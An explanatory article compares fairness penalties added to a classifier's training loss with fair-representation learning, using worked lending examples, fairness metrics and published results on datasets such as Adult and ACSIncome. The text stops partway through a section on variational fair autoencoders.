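# Fairness penalties in the training loss and fair-representation learning: how each works and what it costs in time, memory and accuracy

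## What are the two routes, and what do they try to make equal?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how predictive models treat different groups of people and how to make that treatment more equal. Most of its methods deal with classifiers, models that sort cases into categories such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will not. Classifiers learn from past records. If a bank turned away good applicants from one group for years, or if that group earned less for reasons unrelated to the bank, the records reflect this, and a model fitted to them will usually reproduce the pattern. The characteristic that decisions should not depend on, such as sex or race, is called the sensitive attribute and written S. In lending, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects attributes such as race and age, as Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*.

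Deleting the column for S does little to close the gap between groups in a classifier's predictions. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes an analysis by Calders and Verwer of US census records, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women did, a difference of 0.19. When a simple classifier was trained with the sex column, the difference between the shares of men and women it predicted to have high incomes was 0.34. Without the column, the difference was still 0.28. Other columns can carry some of the same information. For example, where people of one race live in one area, an address reveals much of what was in the race column.

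Two more ambitious remedies came later. One adds a fairness penalty, which measures unfairness, to the quantity that training minimises. The other recodes the data into a fair representation, which reveals little about S, and gives later models only that representation.

### Where each route acts

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Each past loan provides the inputs X (income, debts, job history, address), a label Y that equals 1 if the borrower repaid, and the borrower's group S. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves everyone who scores above a threshold. The decision is Ŷ, which equals 1 for an approval.

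Plain training, which most papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), makes no reference to S. The computer draws a mini-batch, a small sample of perhaps 256 past loans, and computes the prediction loss, a number that grows as the model's scores get further from the labels. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss, and repeats these steps with new mini-batches many thousands of times.

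Most neural classifiers have an encoder, which turns the input X into a list of numbers Z called the representation, and a head, which turns Z into a prediction Ŷ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, write any predictor as the chain X → Z → Ŷ. This includes linear models, where the encoder passes X through unchanged.

The penalty acts at the far end of this chain. The bank keeps its data and its model and changes the loss:

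total loss = prediction loss + λ × unfairness of the predictions

Suppose that in one mini-batch the average score is 0.62 for group A and 0.41 for group B. If the bank measures unfairness as the difference, the penalty term in the loss is 0.21λ, and training can lower the total loss either by predicting better or by bringing the two averages closer together. The weight λ sets how much closing the gap counts relative to predicting better, and λ = 0 is the same as training without the penalty. The bank ends up with a single model that makes one kind of decision.

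The representation route acts in the middle of the chain. The bank, or somebody upstream of it, trains the encoder so that Z contains little information about group membership but still describes the applicant well. The lending team then trains a head on Z to predict repayment. The cards team might train another on the same Z to set credit limits, and neither team needs to know S or anything about fairness measures. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a split between a data producer, who is responsible for fairness, and data consumers, who build whatever classifiers they like. This is a strong promise because it covers even consumers who are trying to discriminate.

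### Four gaps from one table

Suppose the bank's model has judged forty applicants, and that the bank later learns who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 20 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 10 | 5 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 9 | 3 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 10 | 15 |
| Approved among those who would default | 4 | 3 |
| Approved in total | 13 | 6 |

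The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the rate of positive predictions:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)| = |13/20 − 6/20| = 0.35

Equal opportunity looks only at applicants who would repay, and asks that they have the same chance of a loan in either group. The gap is the difference in true-positive rates:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1)| = |9/10 − 3/5| = 0.30

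Equalized odds asks for that and also for equal false-positive rates, the share of eventual defaulters whom the bank approves. The extra gap is:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 0)| = |4/10 − 3/15| = 0.20

A single figure for equalized odds therefore requires a rule for combining 0.30 and 0.20. The rule could be to take the larger of the two or their sum, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

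The base-rate gap involves no model at all. It is the difference between the groups in how often the true label is positive:

|P(Y = 1 | S = A) − P(Y = 1 | S = B)| = |10/20 − 5/20| = 0.25

Researchers weigh these gaps against utility, their word for predictive performance. The usual measures are accuracy (the share of correct predictions), F1 (a balance between finding the positives and avoiding false alarms) and average precision (which summarizes performance over all thresholds). The bank's model classifies 30 of 40 applicants correctly, an accuracy of 75%, and its F1 is about 0.71. It is equally accurate for both groups, with 15 of 20 correct in each, but still has wide gaps on every other measure. This is because its mistakes in group A are mostly loans to people who default, while those in group B are more evenly split between bad loans and wrongful refusals.

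The criteria can also conflict. Suppose a perfect model approves exactly the applicants who would repay, 10 in group A and 5 in group B. Its equal-opportunity and equalized-odds gaps are zero, but its demographic parity gap is 0.25, equal to the gap in base rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, criticizes demographic parity for ruling out such a model, which can hardly be called discriminatory. Following Dwork and colleagues, the paper adds that demographic parity also permits some predictions that are clearly discriminatory. For example, a lender could approve six reliable borrowers in group A and six certain defaulters in group B, and the demographic parity gap would be zero.

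Both objections are reasonable, but they depend on the labels being fair. If a bank has spent years unfairly rejecting people who should have had loans, the labels in its records are unfair too. Kamishima and colleagues call this problem negative legacy and regard it as hard to detect. Equalized odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct, while demographic parity ignores them. Ignoring labels is also practical for a fair representation, because whoever trains the encoder may not know which labels later users will want to predict.

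*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can compute the demographic parity gap on a model's raw outputs, its probabilities or its final decisions. These gaps can differ. If half of group A scores 0.9 and half 0.1 while everyone in group B scores 0.5, both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 approves half of A and nobody in B.

### One statistic or a whole distribution

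A fairness penalty tries to make a chosen statistic of one model's predictions, such as the approval rate or the true-positive rate, equal across the groups defined by S. The representation may still contain information about S, as long as the head's predictions meet that goal.

Fair-representation learning tries to make the whole distribution of the representation Z equal across groups, so that P(Z | S = A) = P(Z | S = B). Suppose an encoder sorts applicants into three cells and describes each person only by their cell. Each group has twenty applicants, with 8, 7 and 5 in the three cells. The head receives only the cell, so if it approves the first cell, it approves 8 applicants from each group, and if it approves the first and third, it approves 13 from each. No rule for choosing cells can produce a demographic parity gap on these applicants, even one designed to. For equalized odds, the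 distributions must match separately among those who would repay and those who would default, as Jovanović and colleagues note, so training the encoder then requires the label.

If the whole distribution of Z is the same in both groups, every head approves both groups at the same rate. If only one particular head is known to give equal approval rates, the two distributions may still differ. The representation route therefore requires more than a penalty on one model does, which makes it appealing for reuse but is also a reason to expect drawbacks.

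### Before, during or after training

Researchers sort fairness methods by when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, such as by reweighting records or altering some labels, and then trains as usual. In-processing changes the training itself. Post-processing adjusts a finished model's decisions without changing the model. For example, the bank could set a separate threshold for each group so that the same share of applicants who would repay get loans in every group, which is roughly the method of Hardt and colleagues. This requires knowing each applicant's group when making the decision, which a lender may not be able or allowed to ask.

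Hort and colleagues collected 341 publications on classifiers for tabular data, up to July 2022. In-processing appears in 212 of them, pre-processing in 123 and post-processing in 56. The counts overlap because 70 publications use more than one type.

Nobody seems to dispute that fairness penalties are in-processing, but sources disagree about where fair representations belong. Jovanović and colleagues describe the whole family as "data preprocessing", and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) also lists representation learning there. A 2022 survey by Wan and colleagues counts both routes as in-processing, which it divides into techniques that put fairness metrics in the training objective and techniques that refine the latent representation. Sources can also classify the same method differently. LAFTR, a 2018 method by Madras and colleagues, trains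 an encoder against an adversary (a second model that tries to guess S). It is one of the representation-learning baselines in *FARE*, but it also appears in *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark restricted to in-processing methods, and *IFFair* (2025) places the work of Madras and colleagues under in-processing.

The disagreement arises because learning an encoder can be seen as either in-processing or pre-processing. It is itself a training run, often with a head attached and a prediction loss in the objective, which makes it look like in-processing. But for someone who receives Z and fits a new classifier, the encoder is a pre-processing step. The method of Shkabrii and colleagues is a borderline case. They train the encoder and classifier together and call the result in-processing, but the fairness terms in their loss act on the representation.

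Labeling a learned representation as pre-processing or in-processing predicts little about how much computation and memory it needs or how well it performs. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), pre-processing works with any model, in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between utility and fairness, and post-processing avoids the burden of retraining. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* describes in-processing as potentially demanding in computation and tied to a particular model. A learned representation can work with any model and still be demanding in computation. It is more informative to know whether training measures unfairness on the predictions or on Z, and whether the encoder will be used with heads that did not exist when it was trained.

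### Origins and test data

Kamishima and colleagues published a penalty for logistic regression in 2012, after a preliminary version in 2011. It measures how much information the predictions share with S. Fair representations followed in 2013, when Zemel, Wu and colleagues proposed recoding each person's data before classification in *Learning Fair Representations*, building on an earlier framework by Dwork and colleagues. They imagined an impartial party that builds the recoding and a vendor who may use only the recoded data. They wrote that their model resembled Kamishima's approach but defined fairness on the intermediate representation and tried to keep the other information in the inputs.

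Four datasets recur in the experiments that compare the routes. Adult holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, usually with sex or race as the sensitive attribute. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced ACSIncome as a replacement. It has the same task and 1,664,500 records from 2018, though many papers use only part of it. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of faces, with labels such as "smiling" or "attractive" to predict and sex or age as the sensitive attribute. Health comes from the Heritage Health Prize, an insurance-style prediction contest. The version that Zemel and colleagues used covers 147,473 patients, and the task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital that year, with whether the patient is over 65 as the sensitive attribute.

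Results on the Adult dataset need careful interpretation because of its $50,000 income threshold. Ding and colleagues found that this threshold sat at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The large majority of people in those two groups are therefore labeled "low", and a standard logistic regression reaches 92.7% accuracy on women against 85% overall because "low" is usually the right guess for them. When they moved the threshold, the size of the gaps changed substantially, as did the accuracy that fairness methods lost.

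Plain training leaves a much larger demographic parity gap on some datasets than on others. Han and colleagues trained plain models on three datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute. On Adult, the model had an accuracy of 85.4% and a gap of 16.7 percentage points. On a 195,665-record portion of ACSIncome, accuracy was 82.3% and the gap was 9.1 points. On CelebA, for the label "attractive", accuracy was 78.2% and the gap was 52.4 points.

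## How does a fairness penalty work?

For a model h with prediction loss L(h) and measured unfairness R(h), the penalized loss is

L(h) + λ R(h)

R should be zero for a model that meets the chosen criterion and positive for any other. It must also change smoothly as the weights change, because training follows gradients. For each weight, the computer works out how much the total would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the total. The demographic parity gap does not change smoothly when it is computed on actual decisions.

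### Why training works with scores

Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, and a small change in one weight raises an applicant's score from 0.480 to 0.481. The bank still refuses the applicant, so the gap in approval rates stays the same. The gap jumps when an applicant crosses 0.5, but nearly every small change in a weight doesn't change it. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and training can't use it to reduce the gap.

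Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, ran into this problem with the 80% rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. Under the rule, one group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other's. If a bank approves 13 of 20 applicants in group A and 6 of 20 in group B, the ratio is 46% (30% divided by 65%). Changes to the bank's scoring leave that ratio the same as long as no applicant crosses the approval threshold.

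The usual solution is to treat the score as a probability of approval. If the bank approved an applicant with a score of 0.48 with a 48% chance, a group's expected approval rate would be the average of its scores, which changes smoothly. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) warn in *FAIRRET* that the bank may still apply a hard threshold in practice. Most classifiers produce a raw output r, which can be any number, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)). A compromise is to use σ(ar) with a large a inside the penalty, which brings scores close to 0 or 1, but the gradient then becomes very small for everyone who is not near the threshold.

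### A penalty on four applicants

Suppose a mini-batch has two applicants from group A, with scores 0.8 and 0.6, and two from group B, with scores 0.4 and 0.2. The group averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so the gap is 0.4. If the penalty R is the square of the gap, then R = 0.16.

Raising one score in group A by a tiny amount raises that group's average by half as much. By the chain rule, the gradient of R on each score in group A is therefore

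2 × 0.4 × ½ = 0.4

and on each score in group B it is −0.4. Training moves against the gradient. If it could adjust the scores directly, with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the scores would become 0.76 and 0.56 in group A and 0.44 and 0.24 in group B. The gap would fall to 0.32 and the penalty to about 0.10. Had the bank penalized the gap itself instead of its square, the gradient would be 0.5 for group A and −0.5 for group B however small the gap became, and it would switch sign when the gap crossed zero.

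In reality training adjusts weights, and these act on the scores through the sigmoid, whose slope is h(1 − h) for a score of h. The slope is 0.16 at a score of 0.8 and 0.24 at 0.6, so the penalty's gradient on the raw outputs of the two applicants in group A is 0.064 and 0.096. The prediction loss has its own gradient. Suppose the applicant with the score of 0.8 did repay. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, averaged over the four applicants, the gradient on that raw output is (0.8 − 1)/4 = −0.05. The total is

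0.064λ − 0.05

If λ is below about 0.78, this is negative and training raises the applicant's score. If λ is higher, training lowers the score, even though the applicant repaid. A higher penalty weight therefore makes training move more scores away from their labels.

### Penalties built on group averages

The mean gap can be adapted to other criteria with few changes. For equal opportunity, the bank averages only over applicants who repaid. For equalized odds, it adds a second gap for applicants who defaulted.

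Zafar and colleagues used the covariance between S and the signed distance d from an applicant to the decision boundary:

Cov(S, d) ≈ (1/N) Σ (Sᵢ − S̄) dᵢ

Here N is the number of people and S̄ is the average of S. In logistic regression, d can be the raw output. If S is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and the four scores above are used as the distances, the covariance is 0.1. With two groups, the covariance equals the mean gap multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in group A, so it carries the same information. Its advantage is that it keeps the problem convex for linear classifiers, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. Only the training objective uses S, so the bank does not need to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision.

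The penalty of Kamishima and colleagues is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Their prejudice index is

PI = Σ P(ŷ, s) ln [ P(ŷ, s) / (P(ŷ) P(s)) ]

summed over every combination of prediction and group. It is zero when the two are independent. To make it cheap to compute, they estimate P(ŷ = 1 | s) by averaging the model's scores over group s. For the four applicants these averages are 0.7 and 0.3, the overall average is 0.5, and the index is 0.082. Because the label is binary, the index depends only on the group averages and group sizes. Unlike Zafar and colleagues' classifier, this one keeps a separate set of weights for each group and so needs S at decision time.

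Buyl and colleagues' fairret framework covers many criteria with one formula. It describes each criterion by a statistic that should be equal across groups:

γ(k) = E[Sₖ(α₀ + hβ₀)] / E[Sₖ(α₁ + hβ₁)]

E is an average over people, and Sₖ is 1 for members of group k and 0 for others. The functions α₀, β₀, α₁ and β₁ select the criterion, and any not mentioned below are zero. Setting β₀ = α₁ = 1 gives the group's rate of positive predictions, and setting β₀ = α₁ = Y gives its true-positive rate. Setting β₀ = Y and β₁ = 1 gives precision, the share of approved applicants who repay. The denominator then depends on the model's approvals, so the statistic is called linear-fractional instead of linear.

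Some fairrets penalize the violation, which is how far each group is from the overall value γ̄:

vₖ = |γ(k)/γ̄ − 1|

Dividing by γ̄ prevents the model from shrinking the violation by lowering everyone's scores by the same factor. For the four applicants, γ is 0.7 for one group and 0.3 for the other, and γ̄ is 0.5, so both violations are 0.4. SmoothMax, one of these penalties, combines the violations with a smooth version of the maximum, log Σ exp(vₖ) minus the logarithm of the number of groups, which is also 0.4 here.

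Violation penalties push every score in a group in the same direction by the same amount, as in the worked example. Projection fairrets can push each score by a different amount. At each training step, the computer searches for the set of fair scores closest to the current ones, holds it fixed, and uses the distance to it as the penalty. Requiring the overall rate to stay at its current value keeps the search a simple convex problem, and ten search steps were enough in the experiments. For the four applicants, both groups must average 0.5. If Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance, the closest fair scores for the group A applicants at 0.8 and 0.6 are about 0.62 and 0.38. The gradient on the applicant at 0.8 is about a fifth larger than on the one at 0.6.

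Buyl and colleagues tested the penalties on four tabular datasets, including ACSIncome, with ten random seeds for each setting. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, both SmoothMax and projection reduced violations with little loss of predictive performance, and projection did clearly better. No method worked well for predictive parity (equal precision) and treatment equality (equal ratios of false negatives to false positives), which are linear-fractional. SmoothMax never made the violation worse, but projection usually worsened both the violation and performance. Part of the reason was overfitting, since SmoothMax lowered violations more consistently on the training data than on the test data.

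The whole framework has two limits. First, training estimates the statistics on mini-batches, and small batches give poor estimates. Even a perfectly fair model will show a gap in most batches by chance, and these gaps do not cancel out because violations are absolute values. Second, the framework can handle several sensitive attributes at once, but it treats each one separately, so it can miss gaps between combinations of attributes. Suppose people with exactly one of two traits score 0.3, people with both or neither score 0.7, and all four combinations are equally common. People with either trait then average 0.5, the same as everyone, and the penalty is zero.

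### When equal averages hide unequal decisions

Now suppose both applicants in group A score 0.55, while those in group B score 0.9 and 0.2. Both groups average 0.55, so the mean gap, the covariance with the score, the prejudice index and the violations are all zero. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves 100% of group A and 50% of group B.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that penalties and constraints that replace decisions with raw outputs have a general weakness, because the gap they measure can differ from the gap in decisions. Adding the same constant to every raw output moves both group averages equally, so the measured gap does not change, but it can move many people in one group over the decision threshold and few in the other.

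Complex models make this worse. Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible classifier on 1,000 records from Adult with a constraint of this type and found that tightening the constraint had no effect on the true demographic parity gap unless they restricted the model's complexity. A flexible model can satisfy the constraint by moving a few people, like the applicant at 0.9, far from the boundary while leaving nearly all decisions unchanged.

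A steeper sigmoid helps in the four-person example. With a = 10, group A's scores become 0.88, group B's become almost exactly 1 and 0, and the measured gap is 0.38. But the two applicants in group B then receive almost no gradient, so nearly all the correction falls on group A.

Lohaus and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which uses the relaxed measure in the penalty but checks the true gap. Their penalty is signed, so varying λ moves the model from favoring one group to favoring the other. They proved that, under certain conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ and is therefore zero at some value in between. Their method searches for that value. The conditions include a strongly convex training problem, so the proof does not cover ordinary neural networks.

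### Penalties that compare whole distributions

A penalty can compare the full distribution of scores in each group, not only the averages. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) note in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* that most earlier measures of demographic disparity use only averages. Their penalties use the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For example, if group A's scores are 0.55 and 0.55 and group B's are 0.9 and 0.2, the averages match, but each of A's scores has to move by 0.35 to match B's, so the distance is 0.35.

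The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) extends covariance to relationships of any shape. Ordinary covariance detects only straight-line relationships. HSIC first uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two values, to represent each variable by a large set of features. It then adds up the squares of all the covariances between the two sets:

HSIC(U, V) = ‖C_UV‖²

C_UV is the cross-covariance operator, which collects those covariances, and the norm is the Hilbert-Schmidt norm. From n people, the computer estimates it as

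(1/n²) tr(K H L H)

K holds the similarity of every pair of scores and L the similarity of every pair of group labels. H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. A common choice for the scores is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(u − u′)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical scores and falls toward zero as they move apart. For group labels, Shkabrii and colleagues use a linear kernel, which is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. With two groups of equal size, the estimate then simplifies to

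⅛ × (average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B)

If the groups have the same distribution of scores, people are as similar across groups as within them, and the expression is zero.

Researchers have applied HSIC to predictions since at least 2017, when *Fair Kernel Learning* added a measure of dependence between predictions and S to the objective of a kernel regression. The method could handle several sensitive attributes at once. In *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues used HSIC and a normalized version of it, and showed that the penalty is equivalent to changing the prior of a Gaussian process, a model that starts from a probability distribution over possible prediction functions. This equivalence gives a principled way to set the penalty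 weight, which otherwise takes trial and error.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness via Independence*, introduced a penalty based on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. For two distributions p and q it is

D(p, q) = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ]

This is zero only if p and q are the same. The estimate uses the same three average similarities as HSIC but combines their logarithms: log(within A) + log(within B) − 2 log(between). The result depends on the angle between the two groups' average kernel features, while HSIC with two groups depends on the distance between them.

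The table gives each penalty for both sets of four scores. The kernel penalties use a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.2. The penalties are on different scales, so only the two values within a row are comparable.

| Penalty | A: 0.8, 0.6; B: 0.4, 0.2 | A: 0.55, 0.55; B: 0.9, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared mean gap | 0.16 | 0 |
| Covariance of S with the score | 0.10 | 0 |
| Prejudice index | 0.082 | 0 |
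| SmoothMax violation | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| HSIC | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 2.57 | 2.37 |

The last three penalties are almost as large for the second set of scores as for the first, so training would continue to change the model. They do not target the approval rate at 0.5 specifically, but two groups with identical score distributions have equal approval rates at every threshold.

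Liu and colleagues compared five penalties on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Training without a penalty gave 85.6% accuracy, a demographic parity gap of 16.5 points and an equal-opportunity gap of 8.4 points. Penalizing the mean gap cut the demographic parity gap to 1.3 points but widened the equal-opportunity gap to 20.2 points, with 82.4% accuracy. The HSIC penalty had much the same effect. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty cut the demographic parity gap to 2.4 points and the equal-opportunity gap to 2.3 points, with 83.3% accuracy.

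This is a good result, but the theory offered for it is weak. Liu and colleagues prove that for Gaussian distributions the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and they call this a tighter bound. A smaller divergence is not necessarily a better penalty, because λ rescales it anyway. The ranking also varies between tasks. With race as the sensitive attribute on Adult, HSIC kept more accuracy than the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty (85.0% against 83.5%) but left a larger demographic parity gap (7.9 points against 2.2), so neither was better on both measures.

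Matching the whole distribution of scores still does not guarantee equal treatment of similar people. Ghassemi and colleagues give an example in which a lender approves 50% of men and 50% of women, but the approval rate for men is 20 points higher within each of three income levels. The overall rates match only because more of the women have high incomes. The researchers' penalties therefore measure the Wasserstein distance separately at each income level and combine the results, for instance as a weighted average.

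### Letting the penalty weight adapt

Fixing λ does not set a limit on the gap. The bank may want a gap of at most 0.05, but it can't tell from the values alone whether λ = 0.5 or λ = 2 would achieve that. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should state non-negotiable requirements as constraints, which here means minimizing the prediction loss subject to gap ≤ ε.

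One way to solve this problem is to let λ, now called a multiplier, change during training. After each step, the computer updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(gap − ε))

where η is a step size. With ε = 0.05, η = 0.1 and a gap of 0.4, λ rises by 0.035. It continues to rise while the gap exceeds 0.05 and falls once the gap is smaller. The model's own update is the same as with an ordinary penalty at the current λ. Setting η = 0 gives back the fixed penalty.

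Penalizing a quantity and setting a limit on it can lead to different solutions. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the loss is cos x, the quantity to limit is sin x, and x lies between 0 and π/2. If sin x may be at most 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, with a loss of 0.87. The penalized objective is cos x + λ sin x. For any λ below 1, its minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x = 1, which breaks the limit. For any λ above 1, its minimum is at x = 0, where sin x = 0 and the loss is 1, higher than necessary. No fixed λ gives π/6. An adaptive multiplier finds it, but only with a damping mechanism added to the update.

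When the loss and the constraint are convex, as in Zafar and colleagues' logistic regression, a suitable fixed λ gives the same solution as the constraint. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties are reasonable when fairness is a preference to weigh against others, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data.

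Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, tested four constrained algorithms on US Census data. Their main test used 17,917 ACSIncome records from Oklahoma, with race reduced to white and non-white. The constraint limited the difference in prediction loss between the two groups, since yes/no approval rates do not suit gradient methods. The algorithms enforce it in different ways:

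- **ALM**, the augmented Lagrangian method, combines an adaptive multiplier with a quadratic penalty.
- **SSL-ALM** adds a smoothing term that holds the weights near a running average.
- **Switching Subgradient** checks the constraint at every step, and reduces either the prediction loss or the violation, depending on the result.
- **Stochastic Ghost** solves a small optimization problem to choose the direction of each step.

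The two baselines were plain training and training with a fairret penalty on differences in accuracy. The table shows test results averaged over ten runs. With two groups, the paper's measure of independence is half the demographic parity gap, so the table shows twice its value.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.1% | 19.6 |
| Fairret penalty | 78.9% | 18.2 |
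| Switching Subgradient | 78.8% | 20.6 |
| SSL-ALM | 77.7% | 16.6 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 76.1% | 17.2 |
| ALM | 75.6% | 11.6 |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider ALM and SSL-ALM the best compromises. The improvements are modest, and accuracy typically varied by one or two points between runs. The test is better evidence of how well the algorithms meet a constraint than of how well they achieve demographic parity, because neither the constraint nor the fairret penalty targeted approval rates. On the training data, ALM and SSL-ALM met the constraint, while the penalized model violated it by a small amount that grew during training.

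A second test used records from Virginia and included marital status, which had five values, as a sensitive attribute. A fixed penalty met every constraint on the training data but eventually broke the one for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained algorithms stayed within the limits and performed about as well overall as the penalized model. They were also less sensitive to their settings than the penalized model was to λ. None of the algorithms has a guarantee for this type of problem, because neural networks violate the assumptions behind the existing proofs.

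### What the penalty leaves in the representation

Every method in this section acts on the predictions or on the losses computed from them. Kamishima and colleagues distinguish dependence between S and the predictions from latent prejudice, which is dependence between S and the other features. In their example, the features have two independent parts, one that determines the label and one that is related to S. A classifier that uses only the first part makes predictions that are independent of S, although the features still depend on S. They chose not to target latent prejudice, noting that laws or regulations rarely require its removal.

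The same can happen inside a neural network. Suppose the bank's encoder describes each applicant by two numbers. Z₁ is the applicant's debt relative to income, which in this example is unrelated to group, and Z₂ describes the neighborhood, which nearly identifies the group. If the head gives Z₂ a weight of zero, the predictions do not depend on S and the penalty is zero. The penalty's gradient with respect to Z₂ is multiplied by that weight, so it is also zero, and the penalty does not push the encoder to remove Z₂. If the cards team later trains a new head on the same two numbers, that head can use Z₂.

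## How is a fair representation learned?

To keep the cards team's new head from using Z₂, the bank has to change the encoder. Z should keep what helps to predict the label and lose what reveals S. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto (2019) add that Z should also keep information about X in general, because later users may need it. Zemel and colleagues described encoding the data well and obscuring group membership as competing goals.

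An encoder can hide group membership S by outputting 0 for every applicant, but that output also contains no information about repayment. Every method below therefore combines a fairness term with a term that rewards useful information.

### One known task or many unknown ones

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, set out the two standard objectives. If the bank knows the task, it trains the encoder together with a head and minimizes

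prediction loss + λ × d(Z_A, Z_B)

where d measures how far apart the distributions of Z are in groups A and B. If it wants to publish Z for tasks that nobody has chosen yet, it replaces the head with a decoder, a network that rebuilds X from Z, and minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × d(Z_A, Z_B)

This version needs no labels. It also keeps more information, because an encoder trained only on repayment can discard whatever does not help predict repayment, including details the cards team needs.

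The methods differ mainly in how they measure d. One measure is the statistical distance, which is the largest difference between the groups' selection rates that any yes/no rule on Z can produce. Suppose an encoder sorts twenty applicants from each group into three cells, with 10, 6 and 4 from group A and 5, 7 and 8 from group B. The rule that separates the groups best selects only the first cell, which contains 50% of A and 25% of B, so the statistical distance is 0.25. Any head that approves or refuses applicants based on Z is also a yes/no rule, so its demographic parity gap on these applicants can't exceed 0.25. The statistical distance also limits how accurately anyone can guess S from Z. The best strategy is to guess A for the first cell and B for the other two, which is right for 50% of A and 75% of B, an average of 62.5%, or (1 + 0.25)/2.

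With three cells, the bank can find the best rule by counting. When Z is a list of numbers from a neural network, the bank can't check every possible rule, so it needs a substitute for counting.

### Prototypes

Zemel and colleagues' method, known as LFR, describes each person by their similarity to K prototypes, which are artificial records that training adjusts. Park, in *Fairness in Learning 2*, gives the weight of prototype k for person x as

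M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

where v_k is the prototype and d is a squared distance that gives each feature its own learned weight. Suppose there are two prototypes and an applicant is at distance 0.5 from one and 1.5 from the other. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. Each prototype also has a learned score. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.74.

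Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y + A_z × L_z

L_x is the error in rebuilding each record as a weighted average of the prototypes, L_y is the cross-entropy of the predictions, and L_z is the sum, over the prototypes, of the absolute difference between the groups' average weights. With two prototypes, if group A's average weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and group B's are both 0.5, then L_z = 0.2. Open-source fairness toolkits such as AIF360 let users set the three A's and K. According to the University of Waterloo lecture slides *Learning Fair Representation*, Zemel and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes and found that using more prototypes improved accuracy but worsened fairness.

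Because each prediction is a weighted sum of the M's, equal average weights give the groups equal average scores, but the distributions of weights can still differ. Suppose there are two prototypes and everyone in group A has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, while half of group B has 1 and 0 and the other half 0 and 1. L_z is zero, but a head that approves anyone with a weight above 0.9 on the first prototype approves half of B and nobody in A. The bank can prevent this by drawing one prototype at random for each person, using the weights as probabilities, and publishing only that prototype, though this adds noise to the data.

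### Autoencoders that receive the group separately

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, used a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder in which the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in Z and then draws Z at random. For each person, training maximizes

log p(x | z, s) − KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ N(0, I))

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution the encoder produces and a standard normal distribution, and it grows as Z carries more information about the person.

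The decoder also receives S directly. If the encoder stores an applicant's sex in Z as well, the second part gets worse and the reconstruction gets no better, so training tends to leave S out of Z.

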